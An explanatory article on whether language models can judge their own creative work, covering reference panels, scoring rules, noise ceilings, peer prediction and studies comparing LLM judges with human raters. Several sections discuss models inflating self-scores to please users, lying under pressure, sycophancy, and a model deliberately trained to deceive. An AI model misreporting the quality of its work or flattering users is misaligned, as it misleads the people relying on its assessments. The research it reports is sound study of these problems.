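# Can language models judge the quality of their own creative and open-ended work?

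## What calibration means when there is no answer key

People use large language models for sums and software, and also for stories, essays, advice and research plans. Anyone can redo a sum and a programmer can run software, but a story is *unverifiable*, meaning that no test, proof or answer key settles whether it is good. Models also give opinions on unverifiable work, including their own, and developers use those opinions to choose between drafts and to train newer models. Researchers need something to compare the opinions with to find out whether they are any good.

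A user asks a model for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, then asks it to score the story out of ten. The model answers 8. This is a *self-score*, a model's rating of work it has just produced. Nothing in the text of the story makes 8 correct, and the user may love the story while a friend may not finish it. The practical way to check the score is to have a specified group of qualified people, the *reference panel*, rate the story independently without knowing who wrote it, and then average their ratings. If the average is near 8, the self-score was right. If it is 5.5, the model overrated its story by two and a half points.

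### The panel and the objection from taste

Psychologists already use panels like this to measure creativity, in a method called the Consensual Assessment Technique. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* (Barbot and Kiekens, 2026) describes the usual procedure. At least three experts, each working alone, read all the works in random order and rate each one from 1 to 7. The researchers average the ratings only if a measure of agreement between the raters passes 0.70. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarises the psychologist Teresa Amabile's guidelines, which have the judges rate the works against each other rather than against a fixed standard.

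The lighthouse story might earn a 7 among school exercises and a 4 among magazine submissions, so a panel's score means little unless we know the pool of works and the scale. A model told only to score the story "out of ten" has to guess both. Some of what looks like an inflated opinion may just be the model's guess that the scale works like school marks, where an 8 is ordinary.

A forecast that a named group of readers will give a story an 8 can be checked against the scores they go on to record. This is true even if a sceptic is right that there are no facts about taste for the panel to settle. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume set out this sceptical view in *Of the Standard of Taste* before arguing against it: "All sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, two readers who feel differently about a poem are both right, much as one dish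 can taste sweet to one person and bitter to another.

Hume held that the "joint verdict" of practised and unprejudiced critics is the true standard of taste, and that who counts as such a critic is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". Immanuel Kant disagreed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Aesthetic Judgment*, he thought that whether other judges agree is logically irrelevant to a judgement of taste. Research on calibration can leave that dispute open, but if Kant is right, a model may have learned nothing about beauty even if it has learned enough about readers to predict a panel's verdicts perfectly.

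Hume also conceded that some differences between good judges are blameless. Ovid may be a reader's favourite at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Two well-run panels of different ages could therefore put the lighthouse story at 7 and at 5 without either making a mistake, which is why a study has to say who its panel was. (Members of one panel disagree too, and their disagreement limits how closely any forecast can match them.)

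### Level and order

*Calibration* means that, over many stories, the ones a model gives a 7 average a 7 from the panel, and likewise for other scores. It is a property of a batch, so one bad miss does not show that a model is badly calibrated. *Discrimination* means that better stories get higher scores, whatever the overall level of the scores. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model can have either property without the other, and that the two failures harm the user differently. Poor calibration makes the user misread the score, while a score with zero sensitivity contains no information about which stories are better.

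A model can make two kinds of errors of level when it judges its own work. *Overclaiming* is reporting the work as better or more complete than it is by the reference standard. *False modesty* is reporting the work as worse than it is by that standard, or listing faults it does not have.

Suppose a panel has rated several hundred stories, and its ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Three models try to match those ratings. Model A gives every story a 5. Model B scores every story 2 points above the panel, and model C scores every story 2 points below it.

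| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a story the panel rates 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Score for a story the panel rates 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Score for a story the panel rates 7 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | 2.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared error after the best constant correction | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gap between a model's score and the panel's. Model A gives every story the panel's mean score, so its error equals the variance of the panel's ratings, 1.5² = 2.25. Models B and C are off by 2 on every story, so their error is 2² = 4. Model A has the lowest error even though it gives the best and worst stories the same score.

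This is because mean squared error equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap around that average. B's error comes entirely from the average gap, so subtracting 2 from every score removes it. Adding or subtracting a constant can't reduce A's error, which is all variance. Yet Model A is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, since the stories it scores 5 do average 5, so calibration cannot be the whole goal.

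The example ignores the ends of the scale, since model B would have to give an 11 to a story that the panel rates 9. Real LLM judges (large language models that rate or compare texts) do reach the top of the scale, and their scores then fail to rank the texts as well as being too high. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had the open model Llama 3.3 70B rate 100 stories by five other AI models, and it gave every story 5 out of 5 for creativity. People who read the same stories, without knowing who had written them, gave an average of 3.27. Subtracting 1.73 from each of the judge's scores would correct the average, but every story would still have the same score, as with model A. The human raters make a weak reference panel, however, because they were a mixed group of academics, students and lay people,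 with about two ratings per story. The judge was also rating other models' work, so its 5s are not self-scores.

A milder case comes from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which compared an automatic judge with human readers on 15 long stories. The judge scored the stories an average of 5.71 points higher than the readers did on a 100-point scale. It ranked the three story-writing systems in the same order as the readers, but the rank correlation across individual stories was only 0.55 (1 would be identical order, 0 no relation), and it fell to 0.38 for style and creativity. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores would correct the average difference but would not improve its mediocre ranking of the stories.

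Such corrections are easy for anyone who has human ratings to start from. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes one that shifts a batch of judge scores until its mean matches the mean of the same user's past ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a more flexible correction, which stretches and compresses the judges' scale while keeping their scores in order, on AI responses that workers had also rated. This cut the average bias to 0.003 or less, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. The paper notes that part of this shortfall comes from noise in the workers' ratings rather than from the judges.

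Training can push a model towards A's behaviour. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the scores that an LLM judge would give their open-ended answers. They observe that if the reward falls linearly with the size of the error, a model can get most of the reward by predicting scores near the judge's average. To counter this, they penalised large errors more sharply and drew some of the training examples evenly from the whole range of scores.

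Good discrimination between stronger and weaker work also deserves some suspicion. In Barbot and Kiekens's 411 short stories, word count correlated at 0.70 with the expert panel's creativity scores. A judge that scored those stories only by length would have looked fairly discerning.

### Expected calibration error

Most research on calibration concerns questions with known answers, where a model states how confident it is and the answer is then right or wrong. If a model states 75% confidence on many answers, 75% of them should be correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error. Sort *n* answers into *B* bins by stated confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

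$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average stated confidence. For stories, the panel's mean rating can stand in for accuracy and the mean self-score for confidence. Model A then has an error of 0, and models B and C each have an error of 2.

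Calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows this with an example about factual questions. One model states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is about zero. Another is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but it is the only one of the two whose confidence helps a user decide which answers to believe.

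Even when questions have correct answers, calibration is harder to measure if those answers can be worded in many ways. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sample many answers from a model, group them by meaning and treat the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They still need a reference answer to mark that group right or wrong. Stories have no reference answer, and stories written from the same prompt do not fall into groups that mean the same thing.

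### Misjudging and misreporting

When a model gives an 8 to a story that the panel rates 5, it may have misjudged the story, or it may have rated the story a 5 and told the user 8, which is dishonest. Better taste can help only with the first problem, and more candour only with the second.

Telling a lie from a mistake requires some idea of what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. They ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again in a setting that rewards a false answer, and count a lie when the second answer contradicts the first. They measure accuracy separately, by whether the belief is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute held more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest under pressure.

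The same design would work for the lighthouse story. A researcher could ask the model to score the story without saying what the score is for, then ask again as a user who hopes to submit it to a magazine tomorrow. If a panel gave the story a 5, two 8s from the model would point to misjudgement, while a 5 followed by an 8 would point to misreporting. An 8 followed by a 5 would be a dishonest report that happens to be correct, and it would count as a success in a study that used only the second score.

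Ren and colleagues' benchmark does not test whether the method carries over to creative work, because they deliberately left out examples whose truth is subjective or widely debated. A neutral question is also less likely to reveal what a model believes about a story. A model that learned to please during training may flatter even when asked neutrally, in which case its two answers agree and the flattery is mistaken for belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts more generally that honesty has no working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Researchers currently lack that insight for much creative work, so a gap between a model's self-score and a panel's score should, on its own, count as overclaiming or false modesty without any judgment about motive.

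Lists of faults are a little easier to check. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a good wine and one detects leather, the other iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Similarly, a reader can confirm from the text that the keeper's name changes halfway through. A complaint that the prose lacks tension has no comparable proof, so only the panel can say whether the fault is real.

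### Three ways to use a judge

Researchers use LLM judges in three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two stories and picks the better one. With a single score, it reads one story and gives it a number. With a rubric, it marks whether a story meets each of several criteria, such as whether the ending resolves the opening conflict. Pairwise comparison often gives the best ordering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study in which pairwise judgements recovered the order of quality almost perfectly and rubric scores barely did. But a comparison doesn't show whether either draft is good, so *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reserves single scores for uses that need calibrated absolute judgements. Even single scores may be used only for ranking. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes the prompt with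 which Claude Opus 4.1 scored stories to train a writing model. The prompt calls for a detailed critique and then a number, with higher numbers for stronger stories, but it doesn't require the numbers to match those human readers would give. All three formats can also go wrong when the judge favours its own writing.

### When nobody can check

A self-score matters only when the reader lacks the skill or time to judge the story. Expert grading is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, specialists took over an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that could reliably forecast its own scores could pick the best of several drafts, hold back when the forecast is low, or pass a hard request to a stronger model.

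Picking the best draft requires only discrimination, and model B would do it perfectly. Deciding whether a draft is good enough to send also requires scores at the right level, and B would accept stories that the panel rates 5 because it scores them 7. Even a correct average may not be enough for that decision. When *Right Order, Wrong Scale* used mean-corrected scores to estimate the share of responses workers would accept, the typical estimate was off by 10.7 percentage points, because the corrected scores cluster towards the middle and too few reach the threshold.

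The user with the lighthouse story has less information than any of these researchers. Correcting model B's scores requires panel ratings for some earlier stories, since without them nobody would know that it adds 2 to every score. A user who sees only a single 8 cannot tell whether the story is good and the model is well calibrated, the model adds 2 to every score, or it gives every story an 8.

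## What theory says about scoring work without ground truth

A self-score is in effect a forecast of the reference panel's rating, so results about forecasting apply to it. A developer who trains a model to score its own work accurately must choose how to penalize errors. Some natural penalties reward the model for reporting a number other than its expected rating, even if it predicts readers very well.

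### Noisy ratings still reward honesty

Suppose qualified readers would give the lighthouse story a 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer can afford only one of them. That reader might say 4 or 8. Marking a forecast against such a rating looks unfair, but with squared error the unfairness does no harm. If the model reports *x*, and the rating *Y* has mean μ and variance σ², the expected penalty is

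$$E[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The reader's noise adds the same σ² to the average loss whatever the model reports. The average loss is 2.25 for reporting 6 and 6.25 for reporting 8. If the target is the average of five independent readers, these losses fall to 0.45 and 4.45. The gap is 4 in both cases, so extra readers make training less erratic without changing the best report.

Statisticians call a scoring formula *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true estimate. Squared error is proper for forecasts of an average. For answers that are either right or wrong, squared error becomes the Brier score, which developers use to train models to state their confidence.

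Under absolute error, the best report is the median, which can be far from the mean. If 60% of readers would give a divisive story an 8 and the rest a 2, the mean is 5.6 but the median is 8. A model scored against individual readers by absolute error should therefore report 8, which will look 2.4 points too high to someone comparing it with the panel's average. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew the true expected value each day with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error.

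### The noise ceiling

Rater noise limits how accurate an honest forecast can appear. Even a judge that knew the average rating qualified readers would give each story would not exactly match an actual panel's ratings, because those also reflect the panel members' moods and quirks. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation with a panel's ratings that any judge could reach.

To calculate it, start with the reliability of a single rater, *r*, which is the correlation to expect between two raters of the same kind. Suppose it is 0.4. If one reader's ratings have a variance of 1, then 0.4 of that reflects differences between stories that readers agree on, and 0.6 is the reader's own noise. Averaging five readers leaves the 0.4 alone and cuts the noise to 0.6/5 = 0.12. The agreed part now makes up 0.4/0.52 = 0.77 of the variance. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number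 of raters *k*:

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The ideal judge's scores reflect only the agreed part of the panel's ratings, not the noise. Their correlation with the panel's average is the square root of *R_k*, because *R_k* is the agreed part's share of the variance in that average, and the correlation between a total and one of its independent parts is the square root of that part's share of the variance.

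| Raters | Reliability of their average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The same raw correlation can therefore be impressive or poor, depending on how many readers' scores are averaged. A judge that correlates at 0.55 with single readers of this kind has reached 87% of the ceiling, but one that correlates at 0.55 with the average scores of five such readers has reached only 63%.

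The ceiling is an expected value, so a judge can beat it by luck on a small set of stories. A judge that knows one reader's tastes can also beat the single-reader ceiling legitimately, because the calculation treats lasting personal taste as noise. Readers may also agree for reasons other than merit. If they all overrate long stories, a judge has to overrate them too to reach the ceiling.

### How an uneven penalty produces false modesty

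Overclaiming worries most developers more than modesty does, so it is tempting to punish it harder. Suppose the penalty is absolute error, at a cost of *a* per point when the report is too high and *b* per point when it is too low. Now nudge the report up slightly. The nudge costs *a* per point if the rating turns out lower than the report, and saves *b* per point if the rating turns out higher. The best report is the one at which the two effects balance:

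$$a\,P(Y<x) = b\,P(Y>x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(Y<x) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the best report is the 25th percentile of the ratings the model expects. If those ratings follow a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, the 25th percentile is 6 − 0.674 × 1.5, or about 5.0, so a model that correctly expects a 6 does best by reporting a 5. Uneven squared error with the same 3-to-1 weights has a milder effect, and the best report is about 5.35.

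The shortfall grows with the model's uncertainty, so adding the same amount to every score won't correct it. For example, a bold story might have a mean rating of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe one a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the 3-to-1 absolute penalty, the best reports are 4.65 for the bold story and 4.66 for the safe one. Readers rate the bold story a full point higher on average, but the uneven penalty lowers its self-score enough to rank it slightly below the safe one.

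Gneiting recommends telling the forecaster the penalty in advance, or naming the quantity wanted and using a penalty that matches it. A user could ask for the score that the story has a 75% chance of beating, and 5.0 would then be an honest answer. But if submitting a weak story is worse than holding back a good one, it seems simpler to ask for the expected rating and set a higher bar for submission, so that the person who bears the consequences decides how cautious to be.

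### When predictability beats quality

So far the story was already written. A developer may want to train the writing and the self-scoring together, with a reward equal to the story's rating minus *k* times the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of σ², so the expected reward is

$$\mu - k\sigma^2$$

The safe story earns 5 − 0.25*k* and the bold one 6 − 4*k*. The safe story scores higher once *k* exceeds about 0.27. Above 1.25, even a blank page that is certain to get a 1 scores higher than the bold story. The model's forecasts stay honest, but it has learned to write stories whose reception is easy to forecast.

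This problem need not arise when answers are right or wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty on stated confidence. They proved that the answer most likely to be correct still has the highest expected reward. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the stated confidence equals *p*, the expected penalty is the variance of the outcome, *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*. The proof does not carry over to creative work because it relies on the mean of a right-or-wrong outcome determining its variance, and a story's ratings can have almost any spread around a given mean.

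The choice of penalty matters even for right-or-wrong answers. Damani and colleagues warn against the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

A larger panel of readers helps with stories. If the spread comes entirely from disagreement between readers, scoring forecasts against the average of five readers cuts the variance to a fifth and raises the break-even *k* from 0.27 to 1.33. It is cleaner to keep the two rewards separate, so that the forecast penalty trains only the self-score, not the writing.

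### A biased judge as the target

Human ratings are expensive. An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute, and Zhang and colleagues used one as their target. The algebra for squared error still holds, but μ is now the judge's expected score. If the judge adds two points to every score, a well-trained self-score will also be two points higher.

A bias that varies from story to story is worse than a constant one. Suppose a panel would rate two stories 5, one of 1,000 words and the other of 3,000. A judge that adds a point for every thousand words would score them 6 and 8. A model that gives its stories those same scores is perfectly calibrated against the judge, but it rates two equally good stories differently because of their length. Averaging a hundred calls to the judge would remove its random noise but not this bias. If a judge were as uniform as the one in Tutone and colleagues' study, a model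 could predict its scores without error by always answering 5.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to earlier methods that used a model's judgement as the target for stated confidence. Its method avoids the problem by checking whether each answer is correct, which can't be done for fiction.

### Peer prediction

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest opinions by comparing them with each other when no ground truth will ever be available. Paying people just for agreeing fails. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why with an example about product reviews, which also works for stories. Suppose half of all stories are strong and half are weak, and a reader likes a strong story with probability 0.85 and a weak one with probability 0.45. If a reader dislikes a story, it is probably weak, but the next reader still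 has a 54% chance of liking it. A reader paid for agreement would therefore earn more on average by falsely saying she liked it.

In *peer prediction*, the organiser turns a reader's report into a forecast of the next reader's report. "Disliked" becomes a forecast that the next reader has a 54% chance of liking the story, and "liked" becomes a forecast of 71%. The organiser then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next reader's actual report. A reader who disliked the story scores −0.69 on average if she says so and −0.75 if she says she liked it, so she does better by telling the truth.

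That conclusion assumes the next reader is honest too. If every reader says "liked" whatever they thought of the story, each earns the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than honest readers get. The organiser also has to know all the probabilities in advance, which is hard for a new kind of story.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, removes the need to know the probabilities. Each reader gives an opinion and also predicts how common each opinion will be among the other readers. The opinion then earns

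$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of readers with that opinion}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

so it pays to hold an opinion that is more common than readers predicted. A separate term rewards accurate predictions.

In Miller and colleagues' example, readers who like a story predict that 71% of readers will like it, and readers who dislike it predict 54%. With many honest readers, the opinions earn these scores:

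| | Strong story (85% like it) | Weak story (45% like it) |
|---|---|---|
| "Liked it" | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| "Disliked it" | −0.73 | +0.38 |

A reader who disliked the story should think it 79% likely to be weak. Her expected score is +0.15 if she reports her opinion honestly and −0.19 if she lies. Readers who liked the story also do best by being honest. Each reader treats her own reaction as evidence of how others reacted, so she expects her opinion to be more common than the others predict.

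The serum rewards sincere opinions, which can still be wrong. In the terms of the previous section, it could reduce misreporting, but it does not improve a model's taste.

### Why copies of one model make a poor crowd

Both methods rely on readers who each bring a separate impression of the story. A developer who samples the same model 64 times gets 64 reports, but they come from the same training and mostly reflect the same view. If all 64 overrate the story and predict that the others will too, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and the scores don't reveal the error.

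Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried the truth serum in this setting. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses to each question, and used the serum score as the training reward. They never told the model which answers were correct. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy on questions that included the opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

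That is encouraging for self-scores that a model inflates to please the user, though the evidence is limited. The researchers ran each experiment once, and three of the four other small models changed little on this test, in either direction. Without the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving one answer to everything. With only that reward, flattery fell nearly as much as with the full score, and the researchers' theory does not explain why. They also note that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error. All the scored answers were closed choices, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for an opinion of a story.

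Using different models instead of copies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

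where φ̄ is that average correlation, and for these nine judges it comes to 2.18. The majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

Multiplying that expression by the correlation gives the Spearman-Brown formula. Correlation between human raters is treated as reliability, but between Kohli's judges it is treated as redundancy because the human labels show that the models make the same mistakes. A story has no such labels unless someone recruits a panel. Five LLM judges whose scores correlate at 0.8 would have a Spearman-Brown reliability of 0.95, far higher than that of the five human readers above, even if their scores correlated only because they all rated ornate prose more highly.

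Models also share mistakes on tasks other than Kohli's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested a voting rule closely related to the truth serum. The rule picks the answer that is more common than the voters predicted. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The rule depends on a minority of voters who know the right answer and expect the majority to get it wrong, and the models seldom included such a minority. Some pairs of models even tended to make the same choice when the researchers showed them random characters and told them to pick a letter from A to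 D.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among independently trained models can pick out good answers to reasoning problems better than process reward models, graders trained to check each step. According to its analysis, this result depends on how uncorrelated the models' errors are. A developer can measure that correlation on maths problems, where the answers are known, but would have to assume it is low for stories.

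The most ambitious attempt so far comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They have a small model predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant earns the improvement in the prediction:

$$\log P(\text{answer}_t \mid \text{answer}_s) - \log P(\text{answer}_t)$$

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low scores of this kind. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. The paper proves its main theorems for a participant who deceives alone and leaves collusion as an open problem.

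The questions in those experiments had correct answers, which the researchers hid during training. Honest answers to such a question have something in common, but good stories need not. Applied directly to fiction, the formula would reward a lighthouse story for sharing details with the other models' stories, such as the keeper's name, and would give little credit to an original one. Applying it to reviews of a single story makes more sense, because two careful readers may well notice the same broken plot. But reviewers from similar models may also share blind spots, and a developer would need at least some ratings from a human panel to find out whether they do.

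## How closely do model judges agree with expert raters?

A model that cannot tell good stories from bad ones cannot give its own stories useful scores. Researchers have tested this ability by having models rate other authors' poems, stories, office work and research proposals, then comparing the results with human ratings. Some studies found close agreement and others almost none. Much of the difference comes from who the human raters were and how far apart the works were in quality.

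### Poems

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in the early 1980s, has a panel of experts rate creativity without set criteria, so each expert applies a personal idea of what is creative. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, report that a typical panel has about ten judges, whose combined ratings often reach reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.9. Individual experts agree much less than these figures suggest. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if ten judges have a combined reliability of 0.8, any two of them correlate at only about 0.29 on average.

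Sawicki and colleagues borrowed parts of the technique but used place of publication, rather than an expert panel, as the measure of quality. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rated 90 poems by human authors. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a web forum where beginners had posted them without getting any praise. The models read 15 poems at a time, scored each from 1 to 5 and ranked them. Their averaged quality rankings correlated with the three tiers at 0.77 to 0.87. In an earlier study, lay readers' quality ratings of the same poems correlated with the tiers at −0.33, meaning they tended to prefer the beginners' poems.

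The models clearly did better than the lay readers, but the test favored them. The tiers are far apart, and the poems had been public for years, so the training data may have included some of them. The format also mattered. Claude's correlation for quality fell to 0.57 when it read all 90 poems in one prompt, and was also 0.57 when it sorted the poems into tiers one at a time. Users who ask a model to score its own work usually give it a single piece and nothing to compare it with.

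### Stories and their readers

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues published an early study of models as story critics, *Art or Artifice?* (2024). They devised 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories, based on the Torrance tests, a long-established measure of creative thinking. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), human raters agreed moderately on individual tests and strongly on the whole set, as one would expect if errors on separate tests partly cancel out. Sawicki and colleagues report that the language models of the time did worse than experts at both writing and evaluating stories.

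Later work made it clearer that human judges do not share a single standard. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 28 readers from top American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader saw two passages of up to 450 words imitating the same famous author, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which.

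When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from a prompt, the MFA readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%, going by the odds ratios in the paper. The MFA readers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

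After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the MFA readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers chose it 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model used fewer clichés than it had before. The MFA readers had also written the human passages, although nobody rated their own, so their original preference for human prose may partly reflect a style that writing programmes teach.

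The study had no LLM judge, but a judge that learned from general readers' choices could predict those readers well and still overrate AI prose by the standards of the MFA group. Lay raters are also an easy standard to beat. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges matched experts' ratings of summaries much better than crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, whatever score the experts gave.

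### Which qualities models can judge

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between criteria. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the other half. Five graduate students, all native speakers but not literary experts, rated the same texts from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The table gives the reliability of the students' average ratings, the noise ceiling (the square root of that reliability), and the average correlation between the seven models and the students.

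| Quality | Reliability of the students' average | Noise ceiling | Models' correlation, human texts | Models' correlation, AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration (detail) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity overall | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
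| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The models reached 63% of the ceiling for originality but only 12% for attractiveness. Differences in the students' taste don't explain this gap, because the students agreed about attractiveness as well as they agreed about originality.

More elaborate methods did not help. Modarres and colleagues gave a model examples that people had already rated, had several models vote, and had them debate, but the correlation for attractiveness stayed between 0.03 and 0.18. Small changes to the prompt also changed the ratings. When the researchers reworded the question about fluency, Claude's new ratings correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones. For elaboration, a count of the different content words in a text correlated with the students' ratings at 0.67, significantly better than the ratings from Claude, the strongest judge overall. A high correlation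 on elaboration is therefore weak evidence of literary judgement.

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed and suggests that models may share only some of people's standards. Novelty seems to be one of the easier standards for models to match. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) had a model rank the novelty of 30 solutions to practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the majority view of human annotators.

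Novelty depends on what others have already done, which a judge cannot see in the work itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, studied written plans for images. An hourglass is a good image for time pressure, but a judge can't tell from the plan alone that many other models also proposed one. Replacing the judge's generic checklist with a list of ideas that other models commonly produced for the same brief raised its agreement with the human majority on novelty by 20.9 percentage points.

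### The help of a reference text

The highest agreement on general writing comes from *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave its judge a good deal of help. The study used 200 writing instructions, each with nine texts by different language models. The instructions asked the models to fill a gap in a passage, revise a draft, expand an outline or write a complete piece. Thirty-six annotators with writing backgrounds, most of them humanities and social science graduates, scored the texts from 1 to 5. Two annotators scored each text, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. GPT-5.2 then scored pairs of the texts, and the researchers counted how often it preferred the same one as the annotators.

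| What the judge had | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a complete piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No scoring rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

The reference text was usually a professional's version of the same piece. Without it, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 56% of the complete pieces, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 pairs per task. With so few pairs, 56% could easily be due to chance.

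Part of the benefit may come from giving the annotators and the judge the same reference text to score against. For the gap-filling task, the annotators' guidelines set the reference at 4 points out of 5, and the judge's prompt set it at 6 out of 10. Raters who compare texts with the same reference will tend to agree, even if they would have disagreed about quality without it. The nine models that wrote the texts were also drawn from a group of 14 that included GPT-5.2, and the paper reports no separate figure for any texts GPT-5.2 may have written.

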